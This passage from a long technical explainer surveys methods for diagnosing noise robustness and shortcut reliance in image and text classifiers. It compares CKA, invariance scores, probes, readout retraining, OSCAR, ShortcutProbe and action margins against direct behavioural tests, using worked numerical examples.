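The results vary so much that the engineer can't rely on a published table to choose a measure for her own model. She has to repeat the selection on her own references, even if she has already chosen a measure for shortcuts. Once a measure separates the noise-trained references from the noise-free ones, she can use the same rank test as for shortcuts, with these two groups in place of the shortcut and core models.

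For image models, the benchmark offers little guidance on whether a measure can distinguish models trained with noise from models trained without it. The three image groups it compared were all trained with noise, at different strengths, so the scores show only whether a measure can distinguish those strengths. The test excludes both vision Transformers because the accuracies of their groups were not distinct enough.

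If the candidate resembles the noise-trained references, the most direct conclusion is that its training had a similar effect on its representations. But blurring also removes fine texture, so a candidate trained on blurred pictures might resemble these references too. The engineer can check this by training a few references with blur. She should also match the references' other augmentations to the candidate's, as far as she knows them, because they may affect its representations. All the image models in the benchmark, including those without noise, were trained on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures.

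A match with the unaugmented references is weak evidence that the candidate lacks robustness. BERT already handled typos well before Klabunde and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered text, presumably because its original training data were so varied. A BERT model fine-tuned only on clean reviews would resemble the unaugmented references and could still handle typos. The comparison can reveal facts about training, such as whether a supplier used the augmentation it claims, but measuring robustness requires altered inputs.

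### A normalized invariance score

To measure invariance, the engineer adds noise to each comparison picture and computes the candidate's representation of both versions. The distance between the two isn't meaningful by itself, because multiplying every activation by ten would also multiply the distance by ten. She therefore divides it by the typical distance between different pictures:

invariance score = mean distance between f(xᵢ) and f(xᵢ′) / mean distance between f(xᵢ) and f(xⱼ)

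Here f(xᵢ) is the representation of clean picture i, f(xᵢ′) is the representation of its noisy version, and the second average runs over all pairs of different clean pictures. A score of 0 means noise has no effect on the representation, and a score of 1 means noise changes it as much, on average, as replacing the picture with another one.

Suppose a model has two neurons and represents two cow pictures as (0, 0) and (0, 3) and two camel pictures as (4, 0) and (4, 3). The six distances between these points are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, with a mean of 4. If adding noise to the pictures moves their representations by 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, the mean displacement is 0.5 and the score is 0.5/4, or about 0.13.

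*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) develops two scores of this kind, one based on variances and one on distances, and applies them to image rotation, scaling and translation. The two are closely related, since the average squared distance between two random draws is twice their variance. These scores can describe a single neuron, a layer or a whole network, which helps locate where the effect of a transformation disappears.

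*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses a different denominator, dividing a network's sensitivity to changes that preserve the label by its sensitivity to generic changes. If blurring a picture moves its representation by 0.5 and a random change of the same size in pixels moves it by 2, the relative sensitivity is 0.25. This shows that the model is insensitive to blur in particular rather than to changes in general. The paper also found that deep networks acquire such invariances gradually from layer to layer, so earlier layers may have much higher scores even when the score in the last hidden layer is low.

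A score of 0.13 is hard to judge on its own, so the engineer should also compute the score for her reference models. If the reference models trained without noise score between 0.35 and 0.50 and those trained with noise score between 0.10 and 0.15 (invented numbers), a candidate that scores 0.13 is about as invariant as the noise-trained models. She should use the same noisy pictures for every model. She should also repeat the measurement at several noise strengths, because two models may respond similarly to faint noise but differently to strong noise.

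### An invariant model can be useless

The normalized score reveals when a model gives every picture the same vector, because its numerator and denominator are then both 0, which makes it undefined. But a model that distinguishes pictures only by something irrelevant, such as the colour of a planted dot, can have a score near 0, because the coloured dot remains visible in a grainy picture. If the dot colours are random, the model's accuracy is no better than chance.

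*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses metrics designed to measure invariance separately from accuracy and loss. The metrics also cover equivariance, where the representation changes predictably when the input changes. The paper applies them to data augmentation and to layers with built-in equivariance. It also examines whether pretrained weights affect a model's invariance and how far learned invariance extends to unfamiliar data. Unfamiliar data matters here because a model may be invariant to noise in photographs like those it was trained on but not in others. The engineer should therefore measure invariance on pictures like those the candidate will process in use.

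Neural collapse can also produce a low score. Suppose two cow pictures are 0.1 apart, two camel pictures are 0.1 apart, and the two classes are 4 apart. The mean distance between pictures is about 2.7, so noise that moves each picture by 0.05 gives a score of 0.02. Dividing by the within-class distance instead gives 0.5, which shows that the noise has a considerable effect compared with the differences that remain within a class. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* includes a class-conditional version of its measures, which also compares only inputs of the same class.

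An average can hide a small group of pictures that noise affects badly. If noise moves 95 of 100 pictures by 0.1 and the other five by 4, the mean displacement is 0.295, the same as if it had moved every picture by 0.295. With typical distances of 4, both cases give a score of 0.07, but only the first is likely to include wrong predictions. The engineer should therefore look at the individual displacements as well as the mean.

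### Why CKA is the wrong tool for this comparison

CKA, which the engineer already uses to compare models, can give misleading results when used to compare clean and noisy representations, as the four pictures of cows and camels show. Suppose the readout predicts "camel" whenever the first neuron's output is above 2, so that it classifies all four clean pictures correctly. The table shows four ways noise could change the representation.

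| Effect of noise | Invariance score | CKA, clean and noisy | Accuracy on noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the second neuron to 1.5 for every picture | 0.38 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Raises the second neuron by 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 100% |
| Raises the first neuron by 2.1 | 0.53 | 1 | 50% |
| Rotates the four points half a turn about their centre | 1.25 | 1 | 0% |

In the third row, both cows cross the threshold and the model labels every picture a camel. CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts each neuron's mean, which removes any shift that all pictures share. In the last row, the cows and camels swap places, so every prediction is wrong. CKA is again 1 because it ignores rotation. CKA falls only in the first case, where the noise does no harm.

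Ignoring rotation is reasonable when comparing two models, because each has its own readout. But a model's representations of a clean and a noisy picture pass through the same readout, which can't compensate for a rotation. Procrustes has the same problem, since it also centers and rotates the representations before comparing them.

A shared shift is plausible. Most convolutional networks use neurons that output 0 when their input is negative. If noise pushes a neuron's input up as often as down, its average output can only stay the same or rise, because the output can't fall below 0. The last hidden layer averages many such outputs across the picture, so noise could raise the outputs of the same neurons in every picture.

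The invariance score detects the shift and the rotation, but it doesn't rank the four cases by accuracy either. Raising the second neuron by 3 gives a higher score than raising the first by 2.1, yet only the latter causes errors. What matters is the direction of the displacement relative to the readout. If δ is the displacement and the readout's weights for classes a and b are w_a and w_b, the difference between the two class scores changes by

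(w_a − w_b) · δ

A displacement of any size at right angles to w_a − w_b leaves the difference between the two classes' scores unchanged. A prediction of class a also stays the same if, for every other class b, the displacement is shorter than the original difference divided by the length of w_a − w_b. In the example, each picture is 2 away from the threshold, so no displacement shorter than 2 can change a prediction. Invariance guarantees the same predictions if every displacement is shorter than this safe distance. If some are longer, the engineer has to check the predictions themselves.

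### Whether two models ignore the same changes

A reference model trained with noise may have become insensitive to other changes too. STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), a method from Nanda and colleagues, compares two models' invariances without a list of changes to test. It takes altered inputs that one model represents like the originals and tests the other model on them.

The score depends on which model is used to generate the altered inputs. Suppose the reference is invariant to noise but not colour, while the candidate is invariant to both. Altered inputs generated with the reference differ only in noise, so the candidate also represents them similarly and the score is high. Inputs generated with the candidate may also differ in colour, which the reference does represent, so the score is lower. To test whether the candidate shares the reference's invariances, the engineer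 should generate the altered inputs with the reference.

Even then, a high STIR score doesn't establish that the candidate ignores noise, because STIR searches for any change the reference ignores, and that change may have little to do with noise. STIR also typically relies on CKA, so it can miss a change that rotates the representations or shifts them all by the same amount. Applying a specific augmentation, such as noise, to the pictures is a simpler and more informative test.

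STIR is more useful for finding invariances that nobody thought to test, but its score depends on how the search works. When Nanda and colleagues searched for the worst case, the shared invariance fell close to 0 even between two adversarially trained networks. They considered this version too pessimistic for comparing models and used arbitrary altered inputs for the rest of their analysis. A high ordinary STIR score therefore indicates shared invariance to typical changes, but does not guarantee it for changes chosen to expose a difference.

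### How adversarial training affects similarity

Adversarial training is an extreme form of augmentation. The developer searches for the small change to each training picture that increases the model's error the most, and trains on the result instead of on pictures with random noise. Raising the limit on the size of the change, ε, makes the model more robust to such changes but usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

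Jones and colleagues found in 2022 that robust image networks trained on ImageNet had highly similar representations, which they summed up as "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". If adversarial training made all models converge on one solution, as this suggests, a single robust reference would be enough for a diagnosis. However, their evidence came from ImageNet alone and relied heavily on CKA.

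Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the comparison with three more measures (Procrustes, Jaccard similarity and representation topology divergence) and two more datasets. They compared models trained on the same data with the same ε, which ranged from 0 to 3 on ImageNet and its 100-class subset and from 0 to 1 on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness, and the measures broadly agreed. On the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity had a significant rank correlation with robustness. Models trained on the 100-class subset were already similar to one another in absolute terms, while those trained on CIFAR-10 were not.

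On the 100-class subset, two models could be very similar whether or not they were robust, so high similarity is not a general sign of robustness. To diagnose robustness from similarity, an engineer needs robust and non-robust reference models trained on the same dataset as the candidate. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich compared only models with equal ε, so their results show how similar robust models are to each other, but not how well a similarity measure would separate them from non-robust models.

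The predictions behaved differently from the representations, as two highly robust models agreed on the predicted class of ordinary pictures less often than two less robust ones did. On the full ImageNet, the models' representations were even more similar for pictures on which two models disagreed than for those on which they agreed, by every measure except Jaccard similarity, which was slightly lower. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich traced the disagreements to the readouts, and found that retraining the readouts made the predictions more alike. A candidate can therefore have representations much like those of robust references and still make different predictions, which a comparison of the last hidden layer would not reveal.

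They also used image inversion, which starts from a picture of one class and alters it until the model represents it almost like a target picture of another class. With a standard model, the result still looks almost exactly like the starting picture, but with a robust model, parts of the target become visible. In one example, inversion with two robust networks added a fish's fins and texture to the picture but not the dark background behind it, which suggests that the networks relied mainly on the fish.

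The similarity of both representations and predictions rose with robustness, including on CIFAR-10, when these inverted images were the comparison inputs. An inverted image contains mainly the features that one model uses, so a second model that relies on other features will represent it differently. An engineer can also use inversion to check a candidate model. If the inverted images still look like the images they started from, the model is probably not adversarially robust, although it may handle random noise well.

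### Accuracy on altered inputs

The direct test of robustness is to measure the candidate's accuracy on altered pictures. Unlike the direct test for a shortcut such as grass, it requires no new labeled photographs, because an augmentation leaves the labels unchanged. The engineer can add noise to the pictures in her test set and compare the candidate's predictions with the existing labels.

An evaluation of robustness to noise should include the accuracy on clean and noisy pictures as well as the difference between them. If one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 76% and another's from 70% to 69%, the second loses less, but the first is still more accurate on noisy pictures. With 5,000 pictures, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

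Testing at several noise strengths is more informative than testing at one, because a model may do well up to the strength it was trained on and fail beyond it. The noise also has to be weak enough for the label to remain valid. If a person can no longer tell whether a picture shows a cow, a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model lacks robustness.

Without labels, she can still count how many predictions change when she adds noise. Every picture that the model classified correctly and whose prediction stays the same is still correct, so

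accuracy on noisy pictures ≥ accuracy on clean pictures − share of changed predictions

If the candidate is known to be 90% accurate on similar clean pictures and noise changes 4% of its predictions, it should be at least about 86% accurate on the noisy pictures. Comparing the predictions takes no more computation than the invariance score, and it accounts for the readout.

A good result applies only to the kind of alteration she tested. Random noise rarely produces the most damaging change, so high accuracy on noisy pictures doesn't show that a model is robust to adversarial changes. To test that, she has to search for such changes on the candidate itself and measure its accuracy on them. If these accuracy tests contradict the similarity comparison, she should judge robustness by the accuracy tests.

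## Telling what a representation contains from what the classifier uses

A representation encodes a feature if an analyst can recover the feature from it, and a classifier uses the feature if changing the feature changes the prediction. Similarity measures take only representations as input, but whether a classifier uses a feature also depends on the readout's weights. A candidate can therefore resemble the shortcut models because it encodes the dot, even if the dot has no effect on its predictions.

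The four-image example shows how large this discrepancy can be. Suppose a model has one neuron that encodes the class as ±1 and another that encodes the dot's colour as ±a. The two neurons are uncorrelated on these images, so YᵀX has a single nonzero entry, which is 4 for the class-only model and 4a for the colour-only model. The norm of XᵀX is 4√(1 + a⁴) and the norm of YᵀY is 4, which gives

CKA with the class-only model = 1 / √(1 + a⁴)

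CKA with the colour-only model = a² / √(1 + a⁴)

Both scores are 0.71 at a = 1, but they depend on the fourth power of a, so by a = 2 they are already 0.24 and 0.97. Neither formula contains the readout's weights, so two classifiers with the same scores can behave in opposite ways.

| Colour strength a | Readout weights (class, colour) | CKA, class-only model | CKA, colour-only model | Predictions follow |
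|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 | the animal |
| 0.5 | 1, 4 | 0.97 | 0.24 | the dot |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.24 | 0.97 | the animal |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 | the dot |

The model in the third row does not use the shortcut, since changing the dot never changes its output. But its CKA with the colour-only model is 0.73 higher than its CKA with the class-only model. Judging by CKA, one would wrongly conclude that the model uses the shortcut, and Procrustes leads to the same wrong conclusion.

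### Retraining only the readout

Trained networks show the same discrepancy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background is a shortcut because it matches the type of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training pictures. The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

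A 50-layer network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced its readout with one fitted by logistic regression on held-out pictures, with equal numbers from each of the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9% without any change to the hidden layers.

Diagnosis by similarity cannot distinguish the original classifier from the repaired one, even though one relies on the background much more than the other. Their representations are identical, so their CKA with each other is 1 and every similarity measure gives them the same scores against every reference model.

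In another experiment, they trained a network on data in which every bird had the matching background. It scored 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network, with its original readout, scored 94%. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on grey, so the first network had learned to recognize the birds almost as well. But the background outweighed the bird when the two conflicted. They found that the network's class scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone, much like the sum in the four-image example.

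How much a new readout helps varies between tasks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gender is a shortcut for recognizing blond hair, and a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. On a sentence-pair task where words such as "never" are the shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 65.9% to 74.7%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed to prevent shortcuts produce better representations. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained each model's readout on balanced data, it was 91.1% and 90%, respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no method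 designed to prevent shortcuts kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points after retraining. Most of group DRO's benefit had come from a better readout.

Weight decay had a similar effect on CelebA. The network trained without it had a worst-group accuracy about five points below the best setting, but the highest of any setting after readout retraining. A training setting can thus change how much a classifier relies on a shortcut without improving its representation of the core feature.

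These results don't show that CKA or Procrustes would fail to separate shortcut models from core models. Both papers measured how well a new readout could recover the core feature, and two representations can allow equally good recovery but encode the shortcut at very different strengths. Waterbirds is also an easy case because most of the useful features came from pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% with a new readout even if it had never trained on Waterbirds.

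Networks do not always learn the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks, without pretraining, on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the shortcut and a harder image in the bottom half as the core feature. When the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new readout still recovered the core feature well when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed cars and trucks, the hardest version. In that case the failure came partly from the hidden layers, so comparing representations has a better chance of detecting it.

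The readout also only partly explains the reliance on texture. On pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, an ordinary ImageNet network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its readout on pictures without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

Klabunde and colleagues' shortcut test probably favours similarity measures for this reason. They trained the convolutional networks from scratch, and in one group the dot always indicated the correct class, so those models could do well in training without learning what the objects looked like. Their language models started from pretrained weights and already had features for the core task. The measures did worse on the language models, perhaps because what a model encodes matches what it uses less closely after pretraining, but the different checkpoints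 and the small number of classes could also explain the result.

### Why easy features dominate

Even when a classifier uses two features equally, its representation may encode one far more strongly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, one that depended on an easy, linear feature and one that depended on a hard, nonlinear feature. It answered both perfectly on new inputs, and both answers came from the last hidden layer through the same kind of readout. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

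In the four-image example, a tenfold difference in variance corresponds to a² = 10. If colour is the easy feature, CKA is 0.995 with the colour-only model and 0.10 with the class-only model. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA. Their two-task network looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one.

This matters for diagnosis because shortcuts are often easier to learn than core features. For example, a coloured dot is simpler than the shape of a cow. A candidate model may therefore look like a pure shortcut model even if it relies equally on both features, or if it has learned to recognize the animal and encodes the dot without using it.

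Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that networks tend to represent a feature more strongly if they learned it earlier or if it is more common in the data. Training on the hard feature first narrows the gap in strength between the easy and hard features but doesn't close it. The gap also persists with regularization such as dropout or weight decay, and similar biases occur in convolutional networks and transformers.

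A network may also fail to represent a useful feature at all. Kirichenko and colleagues report that Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found cases in synthetic data where the hidden layers contained no information about some features that predicted the label. A new readout can't restore a feature that is missing from the hidden layers, though it can amplify one that is weakly encoded.

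Changing the similarity measure is unlikely to solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance. A measure that ignored variance altogether would give full weight to directions that contain only noise. In their two-answer network, at most two directions of the last hidden layer can affect the output, and a measure computed from the representation alone cannot identify them.

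### Models that behave alike but differ inside

The reverse error is also possible. Klabunde and colleagues concede that models with identical behaviour may have different representations. For example, suppose two networks learn the exclusive-or of two inputs A and B, which is true when exactly one of them is on. One network has a neuron for "A but not B" and another for "B but not A", and its readout adds them. The other has a neuron for "A or B" and another for "A and B", and its readout subtracts the second from the first. Both give the correct answer for all four combinations of inputs, but the CKA between their representations is only 0.2.

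Such alternatives exist mainly for nonlinear features, so core models may resemble one another less than shortcut models do. Lampinen and colleagues observed this in networks trained only on the hard task, which were not particularly similar to each other. When they trained networks on several tasks at once, those with hard tasks were more similar to networks trained on easier tasks than to networks trained on exactly the same hard tasks. If an engineer's core references vary this much, a sound candidate could be closer to the shortcut group.

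Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system could use a feature at every step while its internal states looked unrelated to that feature. Lampinen and colleagues mention it as a proof of principle but note that it is too slow for many practical uses.

Klabunde and colleagues respond to the concern about identical behaviour by noting that their tests still show whether a property can be inferred from representations "without supervision". This is a fair defence of a benchmark, which only has to test whether a measure recovers the groups, but an engineer who wants to know what a candidate classifier uses needs further checks.

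### Changing the shortcut

The most direct way to check whether a classifier uses a shortcut is to change the shortcut in the test pictures. Suppose a cow-or-camel classifier follows the dot on a share q of the pictures and correctly recognizes the animal on the rest. With random dot colours, its accuracy is 1 − q/2, because half the dots are right by chance. If every dot has the wrong colour, its accuracy is 1 − q. For q = 0.3, the accuracies are 85% and 70%, so making every dot wrong produces twice the drop. With 100 classes, the two tests give nearly the same accuracy, since a random dot is wrong 99% of the time.

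Both tests need class labels, but the engineer can use a variant that doesn't. She runs the classifier on each picture twice, once with a red dot and once with a blue one, and counts how often the prediction changes. In this example the share of changed predictions is exactly q. With 5,000 pictures and q = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points. She should also make an equally large change that ought to be irrelevant, such as recolouring a different patch of the picture, to check that the classifier isn't just sensitive to edits in general.

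A shortcut can have considerable influence on a classifier without changing its predictions. If the animal contributes ±1 to the output and the dot ±0.8, the animal decides every prediction. But the output has magnitude 1.8 when they agree and 0.2 when they conflict, so a little noise could then change the prediction. Comparing the class scores as well as the predictions reveals the dot's influence.

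She can also calculate how changing the dot affects the output, using the formula from the noise analysis, (w_a − w_b) · δ, where δ is now the resulting displacement in the last hidden layer. In the four-image model with a = 2, changing the dot moves the colour neuron by 4. If that neuron's readout weight is 0, the output doesn't change. If the weight is 1, the output changes by 4, twice as much as when the animal changes. Unlike a similarity measure, this calculation takes into account the readout as well as the representation.

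For a shortcut that can't be edited, such as a patient's sex in an X-ray, the alternative is to compare accuracy across combinations of class and shortcut. This requires both labels for every test image, and one group may score low for another reason, such as having cases that are harder to diagnose.

### Probes and shared directions

A linear probe, trained to predict the suspected shortcut from the representation, measures how well the representation encodes the shortcut. Achara and colleagues show that this can be a poor guide to whether the classifier uses it. They probed the last hidden layer for gender or sex in networks trained on biased data and networks trained on balanced data. They scored the probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

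Probes for the attribute had similar AUCs on the biased and balanced 50-layer networks (0.982 and 0.972 on CelebA, 0.924 and 0.909 on chest X-rays), even though the biased networks had much lower worst-group accuracy. The difference was clearer for InceptionV3, where AUC on chest X-rays was 0.877 with biased data and 0.758 with balanced data. A high score alone would still have been misleading, because all of these networks encoded the attribute to some degree.

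One way to test whether a classifier uses the information a probe finds is to delete the probe's direction and check whether predictions change. Achara and colleagues did this for the biased networks, and it didn't affect classification performance, but the information may have been available in other directions too. Lampinen and colleagues describe the opposite risk, that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause. Deleting or altering a direction is therefore good evidence that a feature is used when it changes the predictions, but weak evidence that the feature is unused when it doesn't.

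Both group accuracy and probes require her to suspect a particular shortcut. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from the classifier's mistakes instead. If it labels some camels as cows, the features that these camels share with real cows may include a shortcut. Their method looks for a small set of directions, given by the columns of a matrix A, and projects each representation v onto them:

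s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The method chooses A so that the readout assigns s to the class the model predicted, whether or not the picture belongs to that class. A penalty keeps s close to v. The method then retrains the readout so that these directions no longer lead to the correct label.

This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 22.0% to 75.0% on chest X-rays, using class labels but no shortcut labels for training or model selection. However, improved accuracy doesn't prove that the method found the right shortcut, because Zheng and colleagues report that even random directions helped in the retraining step. Classes that the classifier confuses can also share legitimate features, such as the four legs of cows and camels. An engineer would have to inspect pictures that score highly on a direction before calling it a shortcut.

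She also needs held-out pictures. Using the Waterbirds training set helped little because the network already classified most of those pictures correctly, which left few mistakes to learn from.

### Attribution maps and action margins

OSCAR (Achara et al.) compares which image regions are important to the outputs of three models: the tested model, a balanced baseline and a model that predicts the suspected attribute. An attribution method estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a model's output. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks them by importance and takes each region's median rank across all images.

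The baseline helps separate the shortcut from the regions that any good model would use. OSCAR regresses the rankings of the tested model and the attribute predictor on the baseline's ranking, then correlates the residuals. For the strongly biased models, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.97, depending on the dataset and settings. As Achara and colleagues balanced the training data, it dropped towards zero for chest X-rays and below zero for faces, although the probe scores for most of the same networks hardly changed.

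This makes OSCAR a better indicator of use than a probe, and OSCAR also produces a map that an expert can examine. But it assumes that the pictures are roughly aligned, so that a region shows the same thing in each. That is reasonable for faces and brain scans but not for photographs of animals in the wild. It can also fail to distinguish two features in the same place, such as a cow's shape and its texture.

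*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence that distances between representations can track what information a model uses. It studies robot policies that choose actions from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each of two tasks always came with its own camera viewpoint, so a policy could ignore the instruction and recognize the task from the viewpoint. At test time, the policies received the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other.

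Their score, the action margin, compares the representation h of a crossed input with two averages from the training pairs. One, c_task, has the same instruction, and the other, c_cue, has the same viewpoint:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

A positive score means that h is closer to the average with the same viewpoint. Across seven policies and three degrees of difference between the viewpoints, the score had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. Computing the score requires no robot trials, only running the policy twice on each starting image, once with each instruction.

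Unlike CKA, the action margin compares a model with itself, so differences in architecture or random seed don't affect it. But it can still suggest that a classifier uses a feature that it only encodes. If training in the four-image example included only cows with red dots and camels with blue ones, the margin for a cow with a blue dot would be (a − 1)/√(1 + a²), or 0.45 at a = 2, whatever the readout's weights. The strong correlation for robot policies suggests that such cases were uncommon among them, but all the experiments involved pairs of tasks, and the same may not hold for a classifier with 100 classes.

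The robot experiments also show that probes can recover information a policy does not use. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method that makes the visual signal for the task less stable, which encourages the policy to follow the instruction. For one policy, the method cut the share of crossed trials in which the robot followed the viewpoint from 99% to 0%, but linear probes could still recover the task from the image features.

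### Explaining a difference

When a candidate resembles neither group of references, the engineer needs to find out how it differs from them. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RDX, a method that finds and visualizes differences between two representations. The paper reports that RDX recovered meaningful distinctions between models with known conceptual differences where existing explanation methods failed. An engineer could use it to compare her candidate with a core model and look for a pattern, such as cows grouped by scenery. That pattern would give her a hypothesis about what the candidate encodes, which she could test by changing the scenery.

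The table sets these checks beside a comparison with reference models.

| Check | What it needs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Count changed predictions | a shortcut that she can edit | how often the shortcut decides the prediction |
| Accuracy with the shortcut randomized or swapped | an editable shortcut and class labels | how many errors the shortcut causes |
| Accuracy by group | class and shortcut labels | which combinations the model gets wrong |
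| Retrain the readout | a small balanced set with class labels | whether the core feature is present but underweighted |
| Linear probe | shortcut labels | whether the representation encodes the shortcut |
| ShortcutProbe | held-out pictures with class labels, including mistakes | directions that may contain an unsuspected shortcut |
| OSCAR | class and shortcut labels, two further models, aligned pictures | whether the model draws on the same image regions as an attribute predictor |
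| Action margin | a known cue and crossed inputs | whether the representation lies closer to the cue or the task |
| RDX | a second model and someone to interpret the result | how two representations differ |
| Similarity to references | reference models and suitable comparison inputs | which group's representations the candidate resembles |

### Whether behavioural tests are enough

The main objection to diagnosis by similarity is that an engineer who knows a shortcut well enough to plant it in her reference models can also plant it in test pictures and run the candidate on them. She has to do this with the references anyway, because measuring their accuracy with random dots is how she confirms that the two groups behave differently. If the candidate has the same classes, she can reuse those pictures and their labels.

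The direct test also takes far less computation. Counting changed predictions takes two passes through the test pictures, while the rank test needs at least 19 trained core models, in addition to the shortcut models, to rule out the core group at the 5% level. The direct test includes the readout, so it gives different results for the original and repaired Waterbirds classifiers.

Comparing representations needs no labels, which is the usual defence of the method and would matter to a hospital that wants to check a diagnostic model on its own unlabeled scans. But training the reference models and measuring their accuracy both require labeled data. When an engineer can edit the shortcut, the lack of labels is little reason to prefer comparing representations, because counting the predictions that change after the edit needs no labels either.

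Comparing representations has a somewhat greater advantage when the person testing the classifier can't edit the shortcut, because she can do it without the labels she would need to compare accuracy by group. But the comparison inputs must not have the same correlation between shortcut and class as the training data. To select such inputs from an ordinary collection, she would need labels for both the shortcut and the class, and with those she could calculate each group's accuracy directly. The advantage remains only if she has another reason to believe that the shortcut and class are unrelated, for example because an unlabeled collection comes from a hospital where the disease is known to be equally common in both sexes. Even then, Klabunde and colleagues' results offer limited support, because they used artificial shortcuts that they could randomize.

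Comparing representations makes more sense when there are no predictions to test. A developer may receive a pretrained network without a readout, or with one for different classes, and want to know what a new readout is likely to learn to use. The relevant question is then what the network encodes. Lampinen and colleagues note that biases in a representation can influence what a system learns next, so a network that encodes the dot strongly and the animal weakly is a risky starting point.

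The same applies to a classifier that resembles the shortcut models but passes the direct test. It is safe with its present readout, but retraining that readout on pictures where the dot and the animal agree could bring the shortcut back. Balanced data can produce a good readout even from a representation that encodes the shortcut, as it did on Waterbirds. The resemblance is therefore a reason to check the data used to train a new readout, but not to discard the network.
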